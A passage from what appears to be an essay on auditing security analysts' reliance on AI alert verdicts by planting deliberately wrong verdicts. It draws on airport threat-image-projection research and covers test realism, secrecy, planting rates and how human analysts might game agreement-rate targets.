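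The measure also became worse at distinguishing between screeners over the four years. As average scores rose and most screeners came close to the maximum, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 grew from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become better at their job or had come to know the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images once the average score approaches 90%.

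An even more important gap for a SOC is that the airport's system didn't provide usable data on false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100%.

### Would analysts notice that a case is planted?

Planted cases work only if people can't tell they are planted. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After a correction for how the researchers chose the images, 34% contained a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Screeners may learn to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons.

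Making a convincing fake is harder in a SOC because a screener has only the image, while a good analyst searches several log systems, looks up who owns the machine and may phone the employee. If the attack exists only in the alert, the searches will find nothing, and the most thorough analysts will be the first to recognise the test. Careful analysts will still rank above the lazy ones who are fooled, but their scores will measure skill at spotting fakes.

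The most realistic way to stage a wrong benign verdict is to have a red team, security staff who play the attacker, carry out a harmless version of an attack on real machines. The logs are then genuine, and the SOC has to fake only the AI's verdict. Replaying an old attack with its full logs takes less work, but the SOC has to update the dates and machine names. Wrong malicious verdicts are easier to stage because the SOC can use any alert it has confirmed to be harmless.

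Airports save work by projecting the same stock of about 2,000 threat images onto new bags. Peh and colleagues describe a similar idea for tests, in which one template produces many questions. Varying some features of the template changes the difficulty, while varying others shouldn't. In a planted alert, changing the employee's name shouldn't affect the difficulty, but removing the log entry that shows where a file came from does. A SOC that varies names and times but keeps the evidence the same can make new cases with little work. It still has to retire them, since analysts talk to each other and, as Peh and colleagues note, a question that circulates no longer measures what it did.

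Keeping tests secret is difficult even for a large organisation. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had run at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials reported trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. In a SOC with a dozen analysts, the person who plants the test cases should not work the same shifts as the analysts.

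Another problem is that planted attacks can be much more frequent than the real attacks the AI misses. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags contained a planted threat. At that rate, an analyst who reviews 500 benign verdicts a week would see about 14 planted attacks, and could reach 100 cases in seven weeks. In the ten-thousand-alert example, the same analyst would see roughly one real missed attack every two weeks. Airports use TIP partly because people tend to miss rare targets. Planting attacks may therefore make analysts more alert, which is welcome, but the score then measures how well they perform when they expect an error every day. They may well do worse if the planting stops.

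### What analysts should know, and how they might play the system

The screeners in the TIP study knew that the system was monitoring them. A SOC should likewise tell its analysts that some verdicts will be deliberately wrong, what it records and who sees the results, but not which alerts are planted. Analysts would probably find out about secret testing, and then they would have reason to doubt every verdict. In the university study, the researchers could see the logs of how analysts used the AI but managers could not, which may be one reason why analysts felt free to use it as they liked.

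The SOC also has to reveal each planted case soon after the analyst closes it. Otherwise someone may isolate a machine because of a fake malicious verdict, or spend an evening chasing an attack the red team staged. The explanation should say that the team altered the verdict. Analysts who think the AI made all these mistakes will underestimate it, and Malamas and Koutras's results suggest that this impression can last. For the same reason, planted cases must stay out of the AI's accuracy score and any case history it learns from.

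If managers judge analysts by their agreement rate, analysts will work towards it. Suppose a SOC expects each analyst to override at least 5% of verdicts, to discourage rubber-stamping. An analyst can meet the target by rejecting every twentieth verdict unread. The resulting agreement rate of 95% is practically the same as a careful analyst's if the AI is 95% accurate. If everyone did this with the 9,000 benign verdicts in the weekly example, the SOC would get about 450 extra false alarms a week and catch about one missed attack every two weeks. A target for high agreement is no better, since the easiest way to reach it is to accept every verdict.

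Analysts can also game planted cases, though less obviously. If the SOC counts only how many planted errors they catch, analysts can look diligent by overriding the AI at the slightest doubt, which creates false alarms that someone has to investigate. Also counting the correct verdicts that analysts reject removes most of this incentive. Requiring a reason for each override, as *AI Decision Review Guidelines* does, helps too, because a reviewer can check a specific claim such as "this address belongs to a business partner". That makes unfounded overrides riskier for the analyst.

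Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, and European rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold. Airports can collect hundreds of results per person, but in each half-year at least half of the screeners still saw too few planted images for a reliability of 0.9. A SOC with only 20 cases per analyst can reasonably use them to estimate the team's overreliance rate and to show analysts which wrong verdicts they accepted. Decisions about an analyst's pay or job would need at least 200 or so cases for that analyst, the number that corresponds to a reliability of 0.8 at the airport.
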